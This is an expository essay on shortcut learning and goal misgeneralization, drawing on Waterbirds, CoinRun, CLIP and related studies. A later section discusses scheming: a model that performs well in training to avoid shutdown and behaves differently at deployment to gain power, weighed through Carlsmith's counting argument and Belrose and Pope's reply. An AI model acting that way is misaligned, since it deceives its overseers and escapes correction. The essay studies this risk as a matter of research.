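The background of a photograph gives a simpler example, because the designer can count how often it agrees with the label. Suppose a training set contains 100 water birds and 100 land birds, and 95 per cent of each kind appear over their usual background. The following table shows what happens to a rule that reads only the background:

| Photograph | Number in training | Number in a balanced test | Answer of the background rule |
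|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird over water | 95 | 50 | right |
| Water bird over land | 5 | 50 | wrong |
| Land bird over land | 95 | 50 | right |
| Land bird over water | 5 | 50 | wrong |

The rule gets 95 per cent of the 200 training photographs right, but only 50 per cent of the 200 balanced ones. A rule that recognizes the birds themselves gets every photograph in both sets right.

With these numbers, the training set contains ten photographs that contradict the background rule. A flexible network can fit them by learning to recognize the birds, or by using the background and memorizing the ten photographs. Both solutions have a training accuracy of 100 per cent, but the background solution scores about 95 per cent on new photographs from the training distribution. A held-out test can therefore expose it, though many designers would be satisfied with that score.

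If the correlation between bird and background rises to 100 per cent, there are no exceptions left, so the bird rule and the background rule fit every photograph equally well, as the colour rule and the tray rule did in the gem laboratory. If the birds are hard to see, the background may be the better predictor, and the failure is then built into the training data.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land, so a network could get all of them wrong and lose just 1.2 percentage points of training accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3 per cent, but its accuracy on the worst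 of the four combinations of bird type and background was 60.0 per cent. A rule based only on the background would have scored zero on that group, so the network had evidently learned something about the birds too.

### Why the easier feature often wins

When two features predict the label equally well, the network's inductive bias determines which one it uses. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with images that had a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph at the bottom. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half determined the label. After training, the researchers randomly exchanged the digits between images, and the network's ability to separate the two classes fell to chance. When they exchanged the vehicles instead, its performance stayed the same. The network had learned to use only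 the digit.

For a more exact test, the researchers used lists of numbers and measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight cuts it takes to separate the classes. One number in each list was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut was enough. Each of the other numbers placed the two classes in five alternating bands, which required four cuts. Networks again used only the simplest feature. They did so even when added noise limited it to 95 per cent accuracy while any of the banded features would have allowed 100 per cent, so that the training data favoured the more complex rule. Combining several networks did not solve the problem, nor did adversarial training, which trains a network on examples altered to mislead it.

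How easily a network learns a rule depends on more than the rule's complexity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can pick it up. The researchers varied availability by amplifying one feature relative to another. When both features were 90 per cent predictive, networks preferred the amplified one. When it was amplified four to one, they favoured it even when it was less predictive than the other. This preference was stronger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units.

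Amplifying a feature is like changing its units: it adds no information about the label, but it can change the rule that a network learns. The encoding of the inputs therefore matters, much as it did for the colour sensor that reports "grue". In a photograph of a bird, the background usually covers more of the image than the bird does, which probably makes the background more available to the network.

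Training can strengthen an early preference. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual classification loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If the background already gives the right label for nearly every photograph, only a few errors remain to push the network to use the birds themselves. The Waterbirds results fit this account. When Sagawa and colleagues ended ordinary training early, accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7 per cent, close to what a pure background rule would achieve. Similarly, animals that have learned to rely on one signal for food sometimes fail to learn that a new signal also predicts it.

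It is less clear how often networks ignore the harder feature altogether. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) finds some evidence that a network that can fit its training set using simple features "forgets" the others. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers showed the extreme form of the bias on partly artificial images, where features are easier to define. The bias seems milder on ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of AlexNet and could recover the shape in 77.9 per cent of the cue-conflict images, but the texture in only 65.6 per cent. AlexNet's representation still contained the shape, even though its final answers favoured texture. In such cases, changing the rule may not require retraining the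 whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the last layer can be enough.

### What group labels and counterexamples add

If the designer suspects the background, one remedy is to record it. Each training photograph then has a group label as well as an ordinary one, and the Waterbirds data form four groups. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all photographs. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimized the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

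max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g].

This method is called group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimization. In the example with 200 photographs, the background rule has an error of 5 per cent on average but 100 per cent in its worst group, so the new objective penalizes it heavily.

On its own, the change raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent on Waterbirds, but left it at 41.1 per cent on a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour was the label and gender the misleading feature. The networks were large enough to fit every training image, including the rare ones, so the loss was already close to zero in every group and there was little left to reduce. But a network can fit the rare training images without learning a rule that works on new ones. When the researchers stopped training before the networks could fit everything, group DRO reached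 86.0 per cent on the worst Waterbirds group and 88.3 per cent on the worst group of portraits. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 93.2 per cent, from 97.3 per cent with full ordinary training.

The backgrounds were already visible in the images. The group labels added only the designer's judgement that the few water birds on land matter as much as the many on water. Someone who cared only about photographs like those in the training set would have no reason to accept the lower average. Labelling every image takes work, and later methods try to reduce it. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 83 per cent accuracy on the minority group of Waterbirds when all the group labels were available, but about 18 points less for its own method, which had only some of them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) uses estimated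 group labels instead.

Group labels don't help when bird type and background are perfectly correlated, because the data then contains no water birds on land or land birds on water, and classifying by bird or by background gives zero loss in the other two groups. The designer has to supply counterexamples, by photographing water birds on land or pasting images of them onto land backgrounds. A single new photograph would rule out the pure background rule, but a network could memorize it as an exception, so the designer needs enough counterexamples to make recognizing the bird the easier solution.

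The repainted ImageNet photographs supplied many such counterexamples for texture. The researchers kept the original labels on the assumption that a cat painted in the style of a landscape is still a cat. Repainting might ruin a set of satellite images, where a field's texture may be what identifies it as farmland. Like the photograph of an emerald on a black tray, counterexamples and group labels deal only with features that someone has thought of.

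## The CoinRun agent and goals that training leaves open

An image classifier gives one answer per photograph, whereas in reinforcement learning a program called an agent takes many actions in a row. The designer supplies a numerical reward instead of a correct answer for each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, to collect more reward. Different goals can earn exactly the same reward, so a designer who sees a trained agent collect plenty of it may wrongly assume that the agent pursues the intended goal.

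### A coin that never moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to the end wall. An agent would therefore earn the same reward on every training level whether its goal was to get the coin or to run to the right.

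The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with other random seeds behaved the same way, so chance does not explain the choice of rule here, although it did for the copies of BERT. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "move right" is easier to learn than going to the coin. The coin may still have influenced the agent slightly, since the agent missed it less often than the researchers calculated a policy that could not see it would.

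A third rule, "run to the end wall", also fits the training levels. To test it, the researchers built a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached this wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agent's network also has a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and so guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different rules, neither of them about coins, even though they were trained together on the same rewards.

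In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about the colour or the shape, which can't be determined from the training mazes.

### Moving the coin in some training levels

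The problem in CoinRun is easy to fix once someone knows about it. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further. This is better than one might expect from Waterbirds, where a few counterexamples in the training set did not stop the network from relying on the background. The reason may be that an agent that misses the coin keeps playing until time runs out, so the unusual levels make up more than 2 per cent of its experience.

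The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. The original 100,000 levels differed in layout, which taught the agent to handle new obstacles, but they could all be completed without looking for the coin. In a maze where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner, an agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

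In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with another training algorithm. Their agent also ran to the end of the level. It earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was apparently collecting coins only by bumping into them. Placing the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to produce agents that found coins wherever they were placed.

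### What counts as the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by what a system does and what it could easily do. A system is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief retraining, gets it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three conditions hold in a new setting:

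- The system is capable of what the intended goal requires.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition excludes failures of capability. For example, when the researchers turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of its map and did nothing coherent.

Langosco and colleagues draw the same line with probabilities. They compare how likely the agent's path τ would be if it came from a reward-seeking agent with how likely it would be if it came from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal. If the agent earns little reward and on average

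p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

it has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, paths that led to the goal's old location came from an agent with a probability of 0.9999. For paths that followed a memorized route and were otherwise random, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The definition by Shah and colleagues does not mention rewards, so it also applies outside reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown letters in an expression such as j + o − 6 and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it asked a needless question when there were none, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2. The prompt included an instruction to give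 the value once all the variables were known, but the ten examples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then answer".

### A wrong reward and a right reward that fits two goals

In all these cases the designers rewarded or demonstrated only correct behaviour. A more familiar problem, specification gaming, arises when the reward is wrong. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for every piece of rubbish it picks up, the robot can score well by spilling rubbish and collecting it again. One can tell the two failures apart by checking whether the bad behaviour earns the reward as written. The robot's behaviour earns a high score, whereas an agent that runs past the coin scores nothing.

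Another agent in the study by Shah and colleagues illustrates the difference. It earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. Nobody had designed the agent to fail, but it followed the new partner and kept receiving penalties, even though it could observe its own score.

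The distinction can depend on details of training that outsiders don't know. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed answers to some harmful questions. It may have seen few such questions in training, in which case "be informative" and "be informative when it is harmless" fitted the data about equally well. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded harmful answers. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

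An agent cannot tell from a correct reward what the designer wants, because it receives only the numbers that the reward function produces during training. Suppose a second designer wants an agent that runs to the end of the level, and gives a reward of 10 for reaching the spot beside the end wall. The coin is at that spot in the original training levels, so training with the same seed gives both designers agents with identical weights. The agent learns to run to the end of the level, which is what only the second designer wanted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the more general result that if a training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one elsewhere.

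### Whether the agent has a goal at all

One might object that the CoinRun agent has no goal and that observers read one into its movements. Belrose and Pope (2024) defend a general view of this kind in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. On their account, a trained system learns many rules of thumb that different situations activate, and talk of goals summarizes the resulting behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Small black dots in the frog's surroundings are usually flies, so natural selection favours snapping at dots exactly as much as snapping at flies. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which of the two the frog is after, and that natural selection could not determine it. Belrose and Pope deny that there is such a precise fact.

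The objection does not affect the experimental result. Shah and colleagues say that their definition does not require an agent to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. "Move right" is a hypothesis about what the agent will do next, and the agent's behaviour at the permeable wall could have disproved it. It is still only a hypothesis, because "Move right unless the level contains a purple door" fits the same test runs. Anyone who ascribes a goal to the agent therefore faces the riddle of induction again, with the agent's behaviour as the data.

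Belrose and Pope add that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is true, but the CoinRun agent went wrong in a situation that its training had not included. Even if we stop talking about goals, we have to ask which behaviour carries over to levels where the coin has been moved, and Belrose and Pope acknowledge that such questions remain open.

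### Searching for revealing levels

Randomizing the coin's position helps only if the designer suspects that the position matters. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a training method that searches for levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, or proxy. They first show why ordinary training may fail. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, it can stop at this one when ε is at least α.

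If 2 per cent of levels distinguish the goals, the policy loses at most 0.02. The theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it shows only that training may produce this policy. In CoinRun, distinguishing the goals in 2 per cent of levels was enough to make a large difference.

The alternative method uses regret, the amount by which a policy π falls short of the best possible return on a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max over policies π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

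where V is the expected return. Training minimizes the largest regret on any level instead of maximizing the average return. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. If a mouse in a maze runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by moving the cheese, and it can keep doing so until the mouse follows the cheese. A policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return on every mixture of the available levels. Real training methods only approximate the ideal. In the experiments they were more robust than ordinary training, but they still misgeneralized sometimes.

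The designer no longer has to name the proxy, but has to provide a simulator that can produce levels where following the proxy differs from pursuing the intended goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels. For the gem laboratory, this would mean equipment that can put any stone on any tray, which a designer who never thought of trays might not have built.

### Asking which goal the designer meant

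A system could instead detect that its examples fit more than one plausible goal, and ask its users. In an old story, which may be only a legend, a network was trained to detect tanks using photographs of tanks taken on sunny days and photographs of empty forest taken on cloudy days. It learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If it could ask users about the pictures it found hardest to classify, it would show them pictures of medium brightness, and their answers would only refine the wrong rule. It would need to find the second rule, "contains a tank", and ask about a picture on which the two rules disagree, such as a tank under clouds.

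It is hard to decide which rival rules are worth asking a person about. Shah and colleagues consider systems that keep every function that fits the training data and defer to a person when those functions disagree. If the system requires unanimity, it may ask far too often. For example, the cubics through (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) disagree at every input except 0, 1 and 2, so a system that kept them all would have to ask about every new input. If the system takes a weighted vote instead, its answer depends on the weights, which are another inductive bias.

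Aligned AI, a company that works on this problem, claims to have solved the CoinRun version. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe the test. Their agent trained on the usual levels and then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward there. The company's algorithm compared these new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures, or the agent could pursue the average of both. The company tested its agents on 50,000 levels:

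| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50 |
| Ordinary training | 59.13 |
| Both candidate rewards kept | 65.42 |
| Coin reward chosen by a person | 71.70 |

These figures are the developer's own, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check them. They are also not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who scored their agents differently. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, so the procedure improved results but did not solve the problem. It did supply two pieces of information that the original training lacked. The 50 new levels showed that the coin can be somewhere other than the right-hand end, and the person's choice settled which of the two the agent should pursue. Armstrong and colleagues expect later versions to make that choice without help, which would require a built-in assumption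 about what designers usually want.

### Agents built on language models

CoinRun's training left two goals open. A designer can remove some of this ambiguity for a language-model agent by stating its goal in words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent given its goal in the prompt in small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. But keys also systematically influenced its behaviour in grids where they had no use. The researchers conjecture that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not always override this association. Langosco and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an agent they trained to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them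 before opening the last chests, though it needed only half of them.

Designers can also score an agent's intermediate steps, not just its final result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, finds that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematical reasoning. That evidence does not show that step-by-step scoring can detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long series of actions. It might not do so in CoinRun, because when the coin lies at the far right, every good step toward the end wall is also a good step toward the coin.

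### A policy that changes at deployment

The most literal counterpart of grue is a policy that behaves as the designer intends until deployment, which corresponds to time t, and differently afterwards. This policy fits the training data as well as one that always behaves as intended. Shah and colleagues describe two such systems, one that does its task because it learned the intended goal and another that has an undesired goal but knows its designers may shut it down if it behaves badly. By assumption, the two behave identically throughout training, so they earn the same reward even when the reward is correct.

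The parallel with grue is incomplete in two ways. First, a network with fixed weights gives the same output, or the same probabilities of outputs, for the same input, so its behaviour can change after t only if its inputs change, whereas grue depends on the date by definition. Second, two policies that will behave differently after t already have different weights, which researchers can examine before deployment, but a gemologist who examines green emeralds before t will find no difference between the green and grue hypotheses. Shah and colleagues recommend research on such inspection, though they don't consider any combination of current techniques a complete solution.

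### Counting the policies that fit

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines an argument that training is likely to produce the second kind of system. He uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as a means of gaining power later. The argument assumes that performing well really is a good means to that end, and it then has three steps:

1. A model that performs well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards gold coins, the model must value gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself.
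2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because each gives it the same reason to perform well now.
3. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore perform well in training, so, other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, which treats training as a random draw from all the models that perform well. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well eat at a Mexican restaurant even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Training may similarly be more likely to produce one class of models. Even if schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, a bias of the same size towards the others would cancel the advantage. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which says that because there are many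 routes to scheming, we should take it seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. Taking other considerations into account, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for advanced, goal-directed models trained by standard methods.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008 functions fit the training set. Nearly all of these functions get almost every other problem wrong, yet the network generalized. Networks can represent bad functions too, so a limit on what they can represent does not explain this success. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but score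 below 53 per cent on a test with two possible answers, while ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 per cent.

They trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing is known to favour one. The result depends on how the possibilities are divided. With 1,000 schemer-like goals and 10 others, a schemer is 99 per cent likely if each goal gets equal weight, but 50 per cent likely if each of the two classes does. This dependence on the choice of categories is Goodman's problem again, and the averaged no-free-lunch theorem likewise assumes that all functions get equal weight.

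This reply defeats the strict argument, which Carlsmith had not relied on, but it is less decisive against versions that count something else. One reader of the essay pointed out that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights. If we count weight settings, we should therefore expect networks to generalize, as the experiments with random networks found. Such a count could still favour schemers if a description of a schemer leaves more of the weights free. Nobody has made this count for a large language model, so this version is a conjecture, but the addition example does not refute it.

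Simplicity arguments don't clearly favour either side. The plainest deployment policy, "do as intended until t, then do something else", needs an extra condition, and networks with ordinary inputs should be less likely to learn it for the same reason that they are less likely to learn bleen. A schemer doesn't need that condition, because one goal explains its behaviour before and after t, and that goal may be very simple. But it has to work out at each step that good performance serves the goal. Harman's measure counts steps of calculation instead of length of description, so by that measure the schemer is the more complicated of the two. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal.

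Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. A figure that low needs positive evidence that training avoids scheming policies, not just a refutation of an argument for scheming. They briefly offer some such evidence, including a bias toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. Their main evidence is that networks generalize well, but this has been shown mostly on tests that resemble training. The CoinRun agent would have passed those tests too, since it could finish any new level with the coin at the right. A policy that behaves differently only at deployment passes every test it cannot distinguish from training, so good scores before deployment are no evidence that a network lacks such a policy.

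## Whether broad pretraining removes the ambiguity

The CoinRun agent learned to look for coins once researchers moved the coin in a small share of its levels, but they had to know that the coin's position mattered. A large enough dataset might include the unusual cases without anyone planning for them. The best-studied test of this idea is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

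CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a representation and one that does the same for a text. Training makes an image's representation similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a polar bear", and CLIP selects the caption whose representation is most similar to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task.

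### One example in a million

The strongest argument that broad pretraining removes the ambiguity is that a broad corpus can distinguish many rules that fit a narrow training set equally well. The web has photographs of cows on beaches and in barns, and drawings of cows with no background. A rule that identifies cows by detecting grass gets these wrong. If two rules disagree about one image in a million, a training set the size of ImageNet, with its 1.2 million images, will contain on average about one image that separates them, with a 30 per cent chance of containing none. A set of 400 million images will contain about 400.

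But if the intended rule gets all 400 of those images right and the shortcut gets all of them wrong, their training errors differ by only 400 in 400 million, or 0.0001 percentage points. In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background reduced training accuracy by 1.2 points, more than ten thousand times that difference, and the network still relied heavily on the background.

A statistician choosing between just these two rules would find the 400 images decisive. Suppose one caption in a hundred is wrong at random. About 396 of the images then support the intended rule and 4 support the shortcut. Each image shifts the odds by a factor of 99 toward the rule it supports, so the final odds are about 10⁷⁸² to one for the intended rule. Training instead works through the images in batches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP with batches of 33,600 pairs in *Does CLIP's Generalization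 Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* At that size, only about one batch in thirty would include a separating image. A large network could also memorize the 400 exceptions and keep the shortcut for everything else. The data therefore rule out the shortcut in principle, but training on them does little to discourage it.

How much the exceptions influence the network also depends on how many pictures of the same subject the corpus contains. If the two rules concern only polar bears, and the corpus has 4,000 polar bear pictures, the 400 exceptions are a tenth of them. If the rules concern dogs, and there are four million dog pictures, only one in ten thousand is an exception. A huge corpus can therefore leave a shortcut in place, though this arithmetic doesn't show that it always will.

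### Why CLIP copes with new kinds of images

Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in nearly the same way as the original. CLIP loses about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible causes to explain this difference: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of captions in testing, and the loss function.

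They needed a measure that doesn't reward a model just for being more accurate in general. They used effective robustness,

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)),

where acc_new(f) is the accuracy of model f on the new test, and β gives the accuracy one would expect there from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score. A positive value means that the model does better on the new test than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

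Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images as the explanation by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness. We would expect this, since a random tenth of a corpus has about a tenth of the separating examples but roughly the same proportion of them.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some models on these images with the text and others on the same images with class labels. Both groups of models followed the same trend on the new tests, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting training from the text network of OpenAI's finished CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness. These models were much less accurate than CLIP, with ImageNet accuracies of around 30 per cent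 for those trained from scratch on the full text, so the experiment doesn't exclude an effect of captions at a larger scale.

In a second experiment, the researchers started from about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They pretrained a network on the images without any text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the new tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 per cent. Neither changing the wording of the test captions nor using CLIP-like loss functions on ImageNet improved robustness.

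Fang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of training images explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied images that nobody has sorted into classes. The experiments are good evidence that the source of the images matters, but weaker evidence that diversity is responsible, since Flickr and ImageNet images also differ in other ways.

### Removing the images that resemble the test

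CLIP may also do well on tests such as ImageNet-Sketch because it has already seen similar images. Researchers designed ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, to be unlike the photographs in ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which has many drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1 per cent of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognized up to 69 per cent of the sketches that had duplicates there, but 35 per cent of those with no close counterpart.

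To remove this advantage, they measured each test sketch's similarity to the closest ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pairs. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.8 per cent on the sketches, down from 50.2. Models trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would score about 14 per cent, so CLIP kept most of its lead over them.

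The result shows that CLIP doesn't just look up similar pictures, but many drawings remained in the training set. The procedure might delete a drawing of a dog that looked like a test image and leave drawings of cats and horses. Any such drawing separates a rule based on outlines from one based on fur, because a line drawing shows an animal's outline but not its fur. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they did not measure performance on a truly unfamiliar kind of image, which would require deleting every drawing, including tattoos and small sketches on objects in photographs. Their finding is what one would expect if CLIP had learned from varied data to use shape more than ImageNet models do, though they leave open which property of the data was responsible.

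### Polar bears on grass

If CLIP learned its shortcuts from the web, tests built around ImageNet might miss them. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal to find them. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. That model recognized 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 per cent on grass.

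Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photographs. The table gives the loss of accuracy from easy to hard photographs, in percentage points, for a medium-sized and a larger network:

| Training images | Medium network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION, 2 billion | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI's own, 400 million | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| DataComp, 1 billion, strictly filtered | 16.1 | 9.4 |
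| DFN, 2 billion, strictly filtered | 14.4 | 10.2 |

Using five times as many LAION images made little difference. Filtering the images and using larger networks helped more, and the largest network trained on two billion LAION images lost 10.6 points. Adding images from the same source keeps the ratio of exceptions to ordinary cases the same, whereas filtering can change it.

Wang and colleagues also found that many ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models. An ImageNet-trained network with the medium architecture lost 10.0 points. This doesn't show that ImageNet training is safer in general, because the researchers picked the photographs on which a CLIP model failed. Some older tests favour CLIP for the opposite reason. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of images that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got wrong.

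The selection also makes it unclear whether the backgrounds cause the failures. A polar bear on grass may be farther away or dirtier than one on snow. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked this by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. If the background caused the whole difference, it should have disappeared. For the larger OpenAI model it fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so a good part of the difference seems to come from photographs that are harder for other reasons. The procedure used the correct label to choose which object to cut out, but a version that didn't use the label gave a similar figure, 8.8. *A Sober Look* therefore overstates how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, though the remaining effect is considerable.

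Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about when CLIP's training should produce this behaviour. They study a simplified, linear version of CLIP in which each image has one object feature and one background feature. The background is a stronger signal than the object, and the probability that it agrees with the label approaches 1 as the training set grows. Suppose the object feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the background feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For a large training set, the theorem gives an accuracy of at least about 98 per cent when object and background agree, and an error of at least about 66 per cent when they conflict. A training set in which the background disagrees with the label once in a million images is close to the case the theorem covers. In this example the background is also the more reliable feature in training, so the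 failure is structural in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues tested whether captions that mention the background help a model separate it from the object. They used images in which each of nine kinds of object usually appeared on its own background colour, and fine-tuned CLIP with captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the colour. Neither kind of caption made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary training with labels did.

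### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has found shortcuts in models that answer questions about images in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduces *SpuriVerse*, a set of 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 kinds of misleading correlation. The set consists of questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered wrongly because of a misleading correlation, plus ten synthetic questions for each kind. The best of 15 models answered 37.1 per cent correctly. This result shows that other models, with different training data, often make the same mistakes as GPT-4o, but it can't be used to estimate how often such models fail in ordinary use, because every kind of question came from a known failure.

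Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of these correlations raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent, and the models also improved on kinds of correlation that were not in the fine-tuning data. They seem to have learned a general tendency to use the whole image, which no single counterexample would teach. This result is encouraging, because varied game levels helped the CoinRun agent only when they varied the coin's position. However, the same procedure produced both the training and the test questions.

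*From What to How* (2025) searches CLIP for internal components that contributed more than expected to confident answers. It finds over 220 failures, including some that involved misleading visual correlations, written words in images, and ambiguous labels such as "crane". CLIP resisted misleading correlations better than simple classifiers did, and larger versions resisted them better than smaller ones, but it handled ambiguous words and writing in images worse. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to inspect 4,096 directions in the weights of a large CLIP model. Switching off those that seemed to encode backgrounds or locations made the model more robust on Waterbirds, so CLIP had evidently learned about the birds as well as their surroundings. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) likewise finds that CLIP learns both kinds of feature but often relies on the shortcut. When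 it had to tell spiders from crabs, it recognized only about 42 per cent of spiders on a beach, which is worse than guessing.

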